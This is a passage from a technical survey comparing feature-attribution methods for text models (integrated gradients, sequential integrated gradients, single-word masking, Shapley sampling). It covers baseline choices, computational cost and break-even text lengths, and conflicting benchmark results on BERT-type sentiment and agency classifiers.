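The argument for the mask token depends on the model's pretraining. Fine-tuning the model as a classifier normally uses texts without masks. The mask token's embedding should hardly change, because a token that never appears receives no gradient. But the layers that process it do change, and nothing in fine-tuning preserves how they respond to it.

Madsen and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-base, using a statistical check for out-of-distribution inputs. Masked texts passed consistently only if fine-tuning had also included masked texts. Some failed after ordinary fine-tuning, so at least some forgetting seems to occur.

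The mask token poses a further difficulty for integrated gradients, because BERT's original training hides only about 15% of the tokens in a text. Masking one word in 25 is well within that range, but a baseline with every word masked is far outside it, even for a model that retains everything from that training. Judged by familiarity, the mask token therefore suits single-word masking and SIG much better than integrated gradients. Yet in Enguehard's results, integrated gradients gains most from it, perhaps because a row of visible padding is worse.

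### Models without a mask token

GPT-2 and most later generative models have no mask token. Enguehard recommends padding for them, and Sinha Roy and Kundu recommend zero or padding. GPT-2 also came without a padding token, so people commonly use its end-of-text marker instead. That marker has its own meaning because it separates unrelated documents in training.

A zero baseline remains common. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looks for the tokens that lead Phi-3 models to label a prompt "Evaluation" rather than "Deployment". It applies integrated gradients to the difference between the two labels' logits, taking 50 steps from a zero baseline. It then discards the scores of the instructions around the prompt, so the remaining scores no longer add up to the full change in output. Keeping the instructions unchanged in the baseline, as Sundararajan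 and colleagues did with their start and end markers, would avoid this.

"Zero" can also mean either an embedding of zeros or the embedding of token number 0. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the second as the baseline for one method, layer conductance, replacing every token's number in the vocabulary with 0 and then looking up the embedding. This gives the embedding of the first token in the vocabulary, which is the unknown-word token for Llama-2 and an exclamation mark for Phi-2, two of the models in the study.

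A true zero vector may cause numerical trouble in generative models. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) replaces some tokens with a fixed vector during further training. When that vector was zero, the gradients often became infinite, and using the mean embedding instead solved the problem. The cause may also affect attribution, because many of these models begin by rescaling each vector to a standard size, and the result changes abruptly near zero. On a path from a zero baseline, much of the change in output could happen before the first step.

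Masked diffusion training removes most of these difficulties. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter diffusion language model from Guide Labs. Like BERT, it learns to restore masked tokens, but the share of masked tokens varies. For each block of text, the training picks a random number $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$. The model therefore trains on everything from nearly intact blocks to almost fully masked ones, so a fully masked baseline is no longer out of distribution. Unlike an ordinary generative model, it has a token trained to represent a missing one.

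This makes the comparison with an absent word meaningful, but the mask token is not neutral in every sense. The model has learned to infer hidden words from their surroundings, so a word it can easily predict may score low even if the output depends on it.

The paper defines a token's attribution score as the drop in a logit when the mask token replaces it, which is exactly single-word masking. However, it computes the scores it displays with integrated gradients from the mask embedding. Its formula does not make clear whether the other tokens change at the same time. If they stay fixed, the result only approximates the masking score. If they change, the scores no longer match the definition, and the path runs through half-masked embeddings that never occur in training. Masking one token at a time avoids both problems, because this model has learned to handle every text the comparison requires.

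## How much computation each method needs

Single-word masking runs the model once for every word, so longer texts need more runs. Integrated gradients runs the model a fixed number of times regardless of length, but each run includes a backward pass. With 50 steps, integrated gradients needs less computation than masking once a text is longer than roughly 100 to 150 words. Sequential integrated gradients (SIG) needs about a hundred times as much computation as masking, at any length, to produce the same scores.

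### Counting passes

Let $N$ be the number of words in the text and $m$ the number of steps. Gradient times input takes one gradient evaluation. Integrated gradients takes $m$, because each evaluation gives the gradients for all the words at once. SIG runs a separate path for every word, so it takes $N \times m$. Masking takes $N + 1$ forward passes, one on the full text and one on each masked text, and no backward passes.

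For a text of $N$ words, the exact Shapley value requires the model's output for all $2^N$ combinations of words, which is over 33 million for a 25-word sentence. In practice, people estimate it by sampling orders in which to unmask the words one at a time. Each order produces $N + 1$ texts, from fully masked to complete. The first and last texts are the same for every order, so each order after the first needs only $N - 1$ new forward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues count $N$ model calls per order, which is nearly the same.

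The table shows the results of these formulas for a 25-word sentence and 50 steps. The last column is based on the assumption that a gradient evaluation takes as much computation as two to three forward passes.

| Method | Formula | 25 words, 50 steps | Equivalent in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 gradient evaluation | 1 | 2–3 |
| Integrated gradients | $m$ gradient evaluations | 50 | 100–150 |
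| SIG | $N \times m$ gradient evaluations | 1,250 | 2,500–3,750 |
| Single-word masking | $N + 1$ forward passes | 26 | 26 |
| Shapley value, 100 sampled orders | about $N$ forward passes per order | about 2,500 | about 2,500 |

Evaluating a single Shapley order takes as much computation as masking each word in turn, but it measures each word's effect in only one arbitrary context, so a usable estimate requires many orders.

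Schut and colleagues' method switches on features in groups and integrates gradients within each group, which greatly reduces computation for images. On ResNet50, one ordering took 696 seconds when color values were switched on one at a time and 0.23 seconds when they were switched on in eight groups. The saving is much smaller for text. For a 25-word sentence, eight groups require eight gradient evaluations, equivalent to 16 to 24 forward passes, instead of the 26 forward passes needed to switch on words one at a time.

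### The cost of a gradient evaluation

Language models mostly multiply numbers by weights and add up the products. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper about models of satellite data, counts the operations for one layer with $n$ weights. For each token, the forward pass takes $2n$ operations, a multiplication and an addition per weight. In the backward pass, computing the gradients with respect to the layer's inputs takes another $2n$, and computing those with respect to its weights takes $2n$ more.

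Training needs the slopes with respect to both the weights and the inputs. The standard approximation is therefore that a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also uses it. Attribution needs only the slopes with respect to the inputs. A layer whose weights stay frozen during training also needs only these slopes, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) counts its backward pass as equal to one forward pass. A gradient evaluation for attribution should therefore take about as much computation as two forward passes, or three if the software also computes the slopes for the weights and then discards them.

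These estimates are rules of thumb. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* reports that the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass computation in training ranges from 1:1 to 3:1, depending on layer type, network depth and batch size. For most deep networks, it is close to 2:1.

Timings by Schut and colleagues provide a rough check of this assumption. On a vision transformer, an image classifier built from the same kind of layers as BERT, one Shapley order over 442,368 color values took 6,064 seconds, or 13.7 milliseconds per forward pass. Their own method took 4.48 seconds for 128 gradient evaluations, or 35 milliseconds each. A gradient evaluation therefore took about 2.6 times as long as a forward pass, which fits the assumption. For ResNet50, which has a different architecture, the ratio is 6.3. Differences in how the software batched the passes could have affected both ratios, so they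 confirm only the order of magnitude.

### The break-even length

If a gradient evaluation costs $g$ forward passes, integrated gradients costs $gm$ and masking costs $N + 1$. The two are equal when

$$N = gm - 1$$

| Steps | Break-even length if $g = 2$ | Break-even length if $g = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 words | 59 words |
| 50 | 99 words | 149 words |
| 300 | 599 words | 899 words |

For a 25-word sentence and 50 steps, masking is about four to six times cheaper than integrated gradients. For a 500-word review, it is about three to five times more expensive. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so with 300 steps, masking is cheaper for every text that fits into the model. (If masking replaces one token at a time instead of one word, $N$ is the number of tokens, and masking reaches the break-even point at a somewhat shorter text.)

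A longer text also increases the computation needed for each pass, but this affects both methods equally and leaves the break-even length unchanged. When the text doubles in length, the total computation roughly doubles for integrated gradients and roughly quadruples for masking.

*Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) gives a steeper rate of growth. It lists the computation for each forward pass as growing with the square of the text's length, and the computation for masking as growing with the cube, because it counts only attention, in which every token interacts with every other. This overstates the growth for BERT-type models. According to the operation counts in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, the part of attention that grows with the square takes as many operations as everything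 else only when the text has six times as many tokens as an embedding has dimensions, which would be 4,608 tokens for the base version of BERT. At that model's limit of 512 tokens, this part accounts for about a tenth of the operations.

### Why SIG is so expensive

A word's SIG score equals its masking score, so two forward passes are enough to compute it exactly, one on the full text and one with the word masked. The full-text pass is the same for every word, so masking needs only one additional pass per word, while SIG with 50 steps needs the equivalent of 100 to 150.

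The computation needed for SIG and masking grows with text length in the same way. Enguehard calls this an important drawback of SIG and suggests using fewer steps for long texts. The avoidable part of SIG's computation is the integration. With 10 steps, SIG still needs 250 gradient evaluations for a 25-word sentence, compared with 26 forward passes for masking. Even with a single step, SIG would take two to three times as much computation as masking, and its scores would only crudely approximate the masking scores.

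### Measured times on short texts

Aghababaei and colleagues timed four methods on their RoBERTa model with 300 Twitter posts of 2 to 14 tokens. Integrated gradients and SIG both used 300 steps.

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| SIG | 4.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.45 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.047 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 |

By the formulas, SIG should take $N$ times as long as integrated gradients. The post lengths were spread evenly, so the average was about 8 tokens, but the measured ratio was 10.2. A plausible reason for this small difference is that the software also ran a path for each of the two markers that RoBERTa adds at the start and end of a text, which would make the average number of paths 10.

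Aghababaei and colleagues write that equivalent results apply to their other datasets. This cannot hold in general if the number of steps stays the same, because the ratio of SIG's running time to that of integrated gradients grows with the length of the text. Their longest texts, tweets about COVID-19, had 25 to 64 tokens, for which SIG should take about 45 times as long as integrated gradients. They avoided most of this extra computation by reducing SIG to 50 steps on all the longer texts while keeping 300 for integrated gradients. With those settings, SIG should take between 7 and 8 times as long on the tweets.

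The times for DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP fit the operation counts less well. DeepLIFT needs only about as much work as one or two gradient evaluations, and GradientSHAP averages the gradient at a few random points. Integrated gradients with 300 steps should therefore take perhaps a hundred times as long, but it took only ten times as long. This is probably because each call to the model has a fixed overhead, which is large compared with the work on an eight-token text, and integrated gradients can process many steps in one call. Aghababaei and colleagues did not time masking, but it would probably take no longer than DeepLIFT, because the nine versions of an eight-token text fit easily into one call.

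### Five days for 2,000 reviews

Enguehard ran SIG with 50 steps on one Nvidia T4 GPU. The SST2 sentences took about an hour per model. A sample of 2,000 IMDB reviews took about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa, or about 216 seconds per review, and about two days for DistilBERT, which has half as many layers.

The formulas account well for these running times. If the SST2 run covered the 1,821 test sentences that Sanyal and Ren used, each sentence took about 2 seconds. With an average of 25 words per sentence and 50 steps per word, that is 1.6 milliseconds per gradient evaluation. An IMDB review took about 109 times as long as a sentence. In SIG, a text ten times as long needs ten times as many paths, and each gradient evaluation takes about ten times as long, so the total time rises by a factor of about 100. A factor of 109 corresponds to reviews of about 260 tokens, which is plausible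 because the average IMDB review has a little over 200 words.

From the same figures, it is possible to estimate what the other methods would have taken on this GPU.

| Method, 50 steps where needed | 2,000 IMDB reviews with BERT |
|---|---|
| SIG (measured) | 5 days |
| Single-word masking (estimated) | 50 to 70 minutes |
| Integrated gradients (estimated) | about 30 minutes |

The reviews are longer than the break-even length, so integrated gradients is the fastest of the three methods. But masking would have taken about an hour to produce the scores that SIG approximates.

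### Batching and memory

A GPU can process many texts in a batch, which reduces the time but not the number of operations. Integrated gradients is well suited to batching because all the points on its straight path are known in advance. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) reports times for a six-layer BERT-type model with batching. A single gradient took 0.01 seconds and integrated gradients took 0.02. LIME took 0.80 seconds with 1,000 altered copies of the text and 8.04 seconds with 10,000, while SHAP took 2.35 and 23.08 seconds for the same numbers of copies. The times for both methods grow in proportion to the number of copies, but SHAP takes about three times as long as LIME, so the time depends on more than the number of forward passes.

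Some path methods cannot compute gradients in batches. Guided integrated gradients, a variant for images, needs the gradient at each point on the path to determine the next point. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) measured 1.6 milliseconds per step for ordinary integrated gradients on an image classifier and 31.7 for the guided variant, about 20 times as long for the same number of gradient evaluations. SIG can use batches because its paths are independent of each other, and Enguehard's software computes gradients for many points in parallel.

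Batching helps only until the GPU is fully occupied. The T4 in Enguehard's experiments was probably close to that limit, so larger batches could hardly have shortened the five-day run, and only a method with fewer operations would have helped. The base version of BERT has about 85 million weights outside its embedding table, so a gradient evaluation on 260 tokens takes roughly 90 to 130 billion operations. The length of the run implies that the GPU performed 5 to 8 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia rates the T4 at about 8 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

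Masking also needs less memory. In a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them, but a backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer to stay in memory. For a 12-layer model, a gradient evaluation takes very roughly 12 times as much memory per text as a forward pass. The same GPU can therefore hold far larger batches of masked texts than of points on a path. The break-even lengths above don't account for memory, so on a GPU with little of it, masking may remain faster for somewhat longer texts.

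### Fewer steps, or better-placed ones

The computation needed for integrated gradients is proportional to the number of steps, and people often use more steps than they need for ranking words. Aghababaei and colleagues tried 50, 100, 300, 700 and 1,000 steps and got almost identical curves for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Only the completeness gap improved, and it improved little beyond about 300 steps, the number they chose. On this evidence, 50 steps would have ranked the words about as well with a sixth of the computation. Using 300 makes more sense when the scores need to add up accurately.

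The number of steps can vary between texts. If the completeness gap is too large with 50 steps, the software can double them to 100 and compute only 50 new gradients. It can reuse the first 50 because the points $k/50$ on the path are also among the points $k/100$.

*XU-RS* (2026), which explains a language model's uncertainty, similarly adapts the number of steps. It integrates from 128 reference inputs to the prompt, using 512 steps for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five. This takes 73,216 gradient evaluations, instead of 262,144 with 2,048 steps throughout. The real saving is smaller, because these totals leave out the earlier calculations and checks. The version with 2,048 steps throughout was not run, so it is unknown how much accuracy the extra steps would have added.

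Another option is to place the steps where the output changes most. In *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI*, Bhat and Raychowdhury (2023) noticed that an image classifier's probability often rises over a small part of the path. In their example, the probability reaches 0.83 after a quarter of the path and ends at 0.89. Evenly spaced steps would use three quarters of the gradient evaluations on the part of the path where the probability rises by only 0.06.

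Bhat and Raychowdhury's method first divides the path into a few equal intervals and runs a forward pass at each boundary. It then allocates steps to each interval in proportion to the square root of the change in probability there. If the probability changes by 0.64, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 over four intervals, the square roots are 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so 64 steps would be split into 32, 16, 8 and 8. Without the square root, the last two intervals would get only about 3 steps each. Bhat and Raychowdhury found that such an allocation left too few steps in regions where the probability changes little. Using more than eight intervals caused a similar problem.

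The method was 2.6 times as fast as evenly spaced steps when both were allowed a completeness gap of 0.02, and 3.6 times as fast when the allowed gap was 0.005. Its extra forward passes took at most 3.2% of the time.

The method should in principle work for text, since it needs only the model's output along the path. It could be especially useful for generative models with a zero baseline, where much of the change may occur very close to the start of the path. However, the experiments used a single image classifier, and the method would treat an interval as flat if the output rose and then fell back to its starting level within it. If 50 evenly spaced steps already rank the words adequately, the main benefit would be a smaller completeness gap. Using a third as many steps would also lower the break-even length from 100–150 words to about 30–50.

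### Scoring phrases before words

Masking can skip much of a long text if most of it has no effect on the output. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies this idea to generative models that answer a question from a set of documents. It scores each sentence by removing it and measuring the drop in the log-probability of the answer. It first scores whole paragraphs in the same way, keeps only the highest-scoring ones, and then scores the sentences in this shortened context.

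For example, if a context has 10 paragraphs of 10 sentences each, scoring every sentence directly takes 100 passes over 99 sentences, or 9,900 sentences in total. If the two-stage procedure keeps the best two paragraphs, it takes 10 passes over 90 sentences and then 20 passes over 19, for a total of 1,280, which is almost eight times fewer.

The same approach works for phrases and words. A 250-word review might consist of 25 phrases of ten words. Masking each phrase and then each word in the five best phrases takes 76 forward passes, including the one on the full text, instead of 251. This is less computation than integrated gradients with 50 steps. If nearly all the phrases matter, the first stage is wasted and the total is slightly higher than for ordinary masking.

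The shortcut assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. Liu and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model and found a correlation of 0.97. But in question answering, a few sentences usually contain the answer and the rest are irrelevant, which makes the assumption easy to satisfy. In a film review, a phrase with one strongly positive and one strongly negative word could have a total score near zero. The procedure would then discard both words, although ordinary masking would find them.

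### Reusing earlier positions in next-token models

In a generative model such as GPT-2, each position in the text receives information only from the positions before it. Masking word $i$ therefore leaves the model's internal results for words 1 to $i - 1$ unchanged. If the software stores these results during the pass on the full text, each masked text requires new computation only from word $i$ onward. Over all $N$ masked texts, the number of positions to compute is

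$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (N - i + 1) = \frac{N(N+1)}{2}$$

instead of $N^2$. For 25 words, that is 325 positions instead of 625.

This technique is called key-value caching, after the two kinds of attention vector it stores. Apart from rounding errors, it doesn't change the scores. Liu and colleagues say it saves about half of the operations, which would double the speed, but they measured a speedup of 1.6 times.

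Caching saves less when the output to explain is a long answer, because the model has to process the answer again for every masked text. With 25 words and a 25-token answer, caching reduces the number of positions from 1,250 to 950, a saving of 24%. Caching saves much more when a long fixed prompt precedes the text. If 400 tokens of instructions precede a 25-word review and the output is a single label, masking processes 10,625 positions without a cache but still only 325 with one.

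For text without a fixed prompt, caching raises the break-even length with 50 integrated-gradients steps from 100–150 words to about 200–300. Integrated gradients can reuse only the results for a fixed prompt that is the same in the baseline, because every step changes the embeddings of all the other words. Caching does not help either method on BERT-type models, because each position depends on the words on both sides.

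Liu and colleagues reduce computation much further by also using a small model in place of the large one. Scores from the 70-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model. Together, their techniques make leave-one-out scoring more than 300 times as fast. But scores from a small model explain the large one only to the extent that both respond to the same words, which a user would have to check. Integrated gradients is also still practical on large models. With 7 to 8 billion parameters, it takes about ten times as long as gradient times input, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

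### The search for anchor words

Discretized integrated gradients (DIG) and its variant UDIG need gradient evaluations as well as a search for words near the path. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that, with 30 steps on the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, DIG took twice as long as ordinary integrated gradients and UDIG took six times as long.

Up-sampling, rather than the search, may be what makes DIG slower. Sinha Roy and Kundu up-sampled every path once in all their experiments, which raises the number of gradient evaluations from 30 to about 60. If the timed runs included this step, it explains the whole doubling for DIG. For UDIG, it would explain a factor of two, and the search would take the remaining time, about as much as 120 gradient evaluations per text. UDIG's search is harder because it looks for words near arbitrary points on a line, while DIG looks only for the neighbors of actual words,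 which can be listed in advance.

Software should also be able to avoid most of UDIG's search by reusing paths, because a word's path depends on the word, the baseline, the number of steps and the embedding table, but not on the rest of the sentence. It could compute the path for "good" once and use it in every text that contains "good". For a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, with 30 points per path and 768 numbers per point, storing all the paths would take about 2.8 gigabytes.

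Sinha Roy and Kundu also compared the methods at equal running time, with 60 steps for integrated gradients, 30 for DIG and 10 for UDIG. Comprehensiveness was 0.242 for integrated gradients, 0.233 for DIG and 0.285 for UDIG. UDIG did best with the fewest steps, and slightly better than the 0.280 it scored with 30 steps. However, UDIG again had the advantage of the mask baseline, and integrated gradients can switch from padding to the mask token without extra computation.

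## Per-word scores against integrated gradients on text classifiers

SIG needs far more computation than integrated gradients with the same number of steps, so it is worth using only if its rankings are better. Two studies compared the methods directly on fine-tuned text models and disagreed. Enguehard recommends SIG, while Aghababaei and colleagues tried it and kept integrated gradients. Neither study tested single-word masking, but SIG approximates the masking scores, so their results are also the best available evidence on how masking compares with integrated gradients for these models.

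### Three models and three sets of reviews

Enguehard followed the experimental setup of Sanyal and Ren, using ready-made sentiment classifiers based on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, and film reviews from SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. SIG and integrated gradients both took 50 steps from a mask baseline. Across the three classifiers, three datasets and three erasure metrics at the 20% cut, SIG did better in 23 of 27 comparisons. The table shows SIG's lead, which is negative where integrated gradients did better.

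| Dataset and model | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, DistilBERT | 0.06 | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| SST2, RoBERTa | 0.18 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| SST2, BERT | 0.21 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 0.45 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.02 | −0.037 | 0.033 |
| IMDB, BERT | 0.54 | 0.062 | 0.100 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, DistilBERT | −0.007 | −0.010 | 0.029 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 0.08 | 0.007 | −0.009 |
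| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.061 |

The largest of the four exceptions is comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB, where SIG scores 0.404 and integrated gradients 0.441. The other three are log-odds and comprehensiveness for DistilBERT and sufficiency for RoBERTa, all on Rotten Tomatoes and with differences of 0.01 or less. SIG beats integrated gradients most clearly for BERT on IMDB, with a log-odds of −2.12 against −1.58 and a sufficiency of 0.124 against 0.224.

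Enguehard writes that SIG "significantly outperforms" the other methods in most settings, but reports no significance tests. SIG's average lead in comprehensiveness is 0.064 for BERT, 0.016 for DistilBERT and only 0.002 for RoBERTa.

The baseline matters even more. When both methods start from padding, SIG beats integrated gradients in all 27 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.20 in comprehensiveness. With the mask token, the lead shrinks to 0.03, almost entirely because integrated gradients improves from 0.19 to 0.39, while SIG only goes from 0.39 to 0.41. Switching ordinary integrated gradients from padding, which people had usually used for text, to the mask token therefore gives most of SIG's advantage.

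For RoBERTa on IMDB, SIG oddly loses on comprehensiveness even though its sufficiency is practically zero, meaning the model is on average about as confident with a fifth of the words as with the whole review. This could happen if many words in a long review each support the prediction. SIG may find enough of them to sustain it, but deleting those words leaves plenty of others. However, the same should then happen with BERT and DistilBERT, yet SIG leads on comprehensiveness for both.

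The experiment can't show whether the half-changed sentences on the path of integrated gradients are a real problem, although Enguehard takes the results as a sign that they are. SIG's intermediate sentences have no effect on its exact scores, so the experiment compares the effect of masking one word in the intact text with an average of slopes along a path from a fully masked text. Integrated gradients could do worse because of the half-changed sentences on that path, or because a row of masks is a poor starting point. The metrics may also favor SIG, because comprehensiveness and log-odds, too, are computed by taking a few words away from the intact text.

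The choice of method makes little difference in many sentences. For "a remarkable 179-minute meditation on the nature of revolution", both methods put "remarkable" and "meditation" in the top fifth. Enguehard finds that the two methods tend to agree on short sentences and disagree more on longer ones. This would be expected if the disagreements come from interactions between words, since longer sentences have more of them.

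### Equal numbers of gradient evaluations

Enguehard compared SIG and integrated gradients at equal compute, using BERT on SST2. Sentences average 25 words, so SIG with 10 steps per word takes about 250 gradient evaluations per sentence. Integrated gradients got either 250 steps for every sentence or $10N$ steps for a sentence of $N$ words.

| Method | Steps | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
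|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| Integrated gradients | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 |
| Integrated gradients | $10N$ | −0.998 | 0.351 | 0.352 |
| SIG | 10 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 |
| SIG | 50 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

With 10 steps each, SIG outperforms integrated gradients on all three metrics. Using five times as many steps hardly improves the scores of integrated gradients, so its lower scores here are not due to a rough approximation of the integral.

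With fewer steps, SIG's log-odds are slightly worse (−1.14 instead of −1.19). Its exact scores don't depend on the number of steps, so the whole difference between the last two rows is integration error. Single-word masking has no integration error, so if reducing this error keeps improving the results, masking would do at least as well as SIG with 50 steps. That is only an extrapolation, and for discretized integrated gradients, a more accurate integral did not improve log-odds.

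The size of the integration error is a little surprising if the experiments used the published code's default settings. By default, tint places its steps by Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which with 10 points integrates any polynomial up to degree 19 exactly. A visible difference between 10 and 50 steps would then mean that the output changes sharply somewhere along a word's path. However, the paper mentions only Riemann summation, and an error of this size would be unremarkable with evenly spaced points.

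Based on this test, Enguehard recommends SIG with few steps over integrated gradients for long texts. The test did not include long texts or a model for which SIG's lead is small. Reducing the steps from 50 to 10 lowered SIG's comprehensiveness by 0.019. A drop that large would erase more than half of its lead for DistilBERT or RoBERTa on SST2, and all of it for RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes.

### A model that rates agency

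Aghababaei and colleagues used BERTAgent, the RoBERTa model that rates how goal-directed a text is, a quality that psychologists call agency. They drew samples from four collections, with roughly equal numbers of texts at each length:

| Texts | Sample | Length in tokens | SIG steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets about COVID-19 | 1,600 | 25–64 | 50 |
| Sentences from IMDB reviews | 1,500 | 1–49 | 50 |
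| Sentences from women's stories of verbal aggression | 1,335 | 5–40 | 50 |
| Twitter snippets | 300 | 2–14 | 300 |

Integrated gradients used 300 steps throughout. Both methods used a zero baseline, which had been among the best for integrated gradients in an earlier test on this model. Aghababaei and colleagues ranked the tokens by the absolute value of their scores, then removed or kept between 10% and 85% of them.

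SIG improved on integrated gradients only in comprehensiveness, and only on the Twitter snippets. Aghababaei and colleagues also pooled the four collections and plotted the results at the 20% cut against text length. Comprehensiveness improved only in texts of up to about ten tokens, and sufficiency did not improve at any length. SIG also took ten times as long on the snippets, so they chose integrated gradients.

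The difference between the methods was probably small. The paper shows the results as curves without printing the values, and Aghababaei's master's thesis describes the same experiments quite differently. In the thesis, SIG has the highest comprehensiveness and the lowest sufficiency overall and is ranked the most faithful method, with integrated gradients close behind. Aghababaei still prefers integrated gradients because it needs less computation. The two accounts would be hard to reconcile if the curves were far apart.

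The two studies do agree that DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP are the weaker methods. Aghababaei and colleagues found them worst on all four collections. In Enguehard's results for BERT on SST2, DeepLIFT has a comprehensiveness of 0.090 and GradientSHAP 0.219, far below integrated gradients at 0.345 and SIG at 0.392.

### Why SIG wins on very short texts

SIG's success on short texts may come from how the code in Aghababaei's master's thesis calculates the number of tokens to cut. The code multiplies the number of tokens in the input by the size of the cut and rounds down, so at 20%, an input of 5 to 9 tokens loses one token and an input of 10 to 14 loses two.

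If the test removes only one token, the best choice is the token whose removal changes the rating most. SIG's absolute score measures nearly the same change, but it replaces the token with a zero vector instead of deleting it. Suppose deleting each of four tokens changes the rating by 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02. A method that scores tokens by these changes picks the first, and no other method can get a higher comprehensiveness.

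This guarantee disappears when the test removes two or more tokens, because the two tokens with the greatest separate effects may not be the pair with the greatest joint effect. It also never applies to sufficiency, which keeps the top token and removes all the others. This explanation fits both the limit of about ten tokens and the lack of gain in sufficiency, although nobody has tested it. If it is right, SIG's better results on short texts come largely from how the test works and are weak evidence of greater faithfulness.

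### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in so many ways that no single cause can be isolated.

| | Sentiment experiments | Agency experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Models | BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Output | Positive or negative class | Rating |
| Baseline | Mask, with padding as a check | Zero |
| Steps for IG and SIG | 50 and 50 | 300 and 50, or 300 and 300 |
| Ranking of words | Signed | Absolute |
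| Change in output | Signed | Absolute |
| Share of words removed | 20% | 10% to 85% |

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. With RoBERTa and the mask baseline, Enguehard found almost no difference in comprehensiveness between SIG and integrated gradients, and SIG had worse sufficiency on one of three datasets. A near tie on another RoBERTa model would therefore not be surprising. Most of SIG's lead comes from the results on BERT, which Aghababaei and colleagues did not test.

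#### Baseline

In both studies, SIG has little or no lead over integrated gradients when integrated gradients starts from a baseline that suits it (the mask token for the sentiment models and zero for BERTAgent). SIG has a large lead only with a padding baseline, which suits integrated gradients poorly. The choice of baseline plausibly explains the whole pattern, but the two groups of models also differ in other ways.

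The zero baseline may also have hurt SIG's results. Aghababaei and colleagues describe SIG as replacing each word with the mask token, but they ran it with a zero baseline, which is the default in tint. In the sentiment experiments, SIG's results for RoBERTa were sensitive to the choice of replacement token. The four-baseline test on BERTAgent covered only integrated gradients, so it's unknown whether SIG would have done better with another baseline.

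#### Steps

On three of the four collections, SIG used a sixth as many steps as integrated gradients, so its scores contained more integration error. SIG did best on the snippets, the only texts on which it used 300 steps.

This is unlikely to be the main cause. Judging by the sample sizes, only about 30% of the texts of up to ten tokens were snippets. The rest came from the IMDB sentences and the stories, on which SIG had 50 steps, yet the pooled results show the advantage at these lengths. In Enguehard's test, even cutting the steps from 50 to 10 had only a modest effect.

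#### Ranking and measuring by absolute size

Ranking words by absolute score makes sense for a rating, because a word can matter by raising or lowering it. But the words removed can then have opposite effects that cancel out, as in the earlier example of "funny" and "drags".

Both methods face this problem, and it isn't clear which one it affects more. When words interact, the two methods can give the same word scores of different sizes or even opposite signs. In the "not good" example, masking gave "good" a score of −1 and integrated gradients gave it zero, so a ranking by absolute score would place the word very differently. Neither study ranked the same scores both ways.

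Taking the absolute value of the change in output also means that a poor ranking gets some credit for causing a change in either direction, which could narrow the differences between methods. For example, if removing the chosen words raises the rating by 0.1 in one text and lowers it by 0.1 in another, the signed changes average zero but the absolute changes average 0.1.

#### Rating or classification

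Removing one decisive word can sharply lower a confident classifier's confidence, whereas a rating may shift more gradually. Per-word scores might be better at finding a single decisive word, and integrated gradients at finding groups of words that matter together. This is a guess, but it would favor SIG on sentiment and integrated gradients on agency.

The agency texts may also have contained little for either method to detect. Aghababaei and colleagues selected them by length, not rating, though for a later check by psychologists they used only texts with an absolute rating above 0.2. Many tweets and film-review sentences probably contain little about goals, and where the rating is near zero, much of the change after removing words may be noise.

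#### How words are removed

Both studies delete words to measure comprehensiveness, so the removal method can't easily explain their different results on that metric. For log-odds, however, Enguehard seems to replace the top words with the baseline token, just as SIG does one word at a time, which may favor SIG. Aghababaei and colleagues did not use log-odds.

It is less clear how either study computed sufficiency. Enguehard writes that the metrics mask the top or bottom 20% of words. Read literally, sufficiency would remove only the least important fifth, a much easier test than keeping only the top fifth. But the accuracy metric in tint has an option to keep only the top fifth, and the large reported sufficiency values, such as 0.439 for gradient times input with BERT on SST2, fit that version better.

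More seriously, the code in Aghababaei's master's thesis would normally delete the start marker when it computes sufficiency. It keeps the positions with the largest absolute scores and deletes the rest, and the start marker's score is zero because its embedding is the same in the text and in the baseline. BERTAgent computes its rating from the model's output at the start marker. Without the marker, the rating would come from the first remaining word, a position the model was never trained to use for this purpose. Unless another part of the software puts the marker back, the sufficiency results are hard to interpret for either method. Comprehensiveness doesn't have this problem, because a token with a score of zero is among the last to be removed.

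### Later studies

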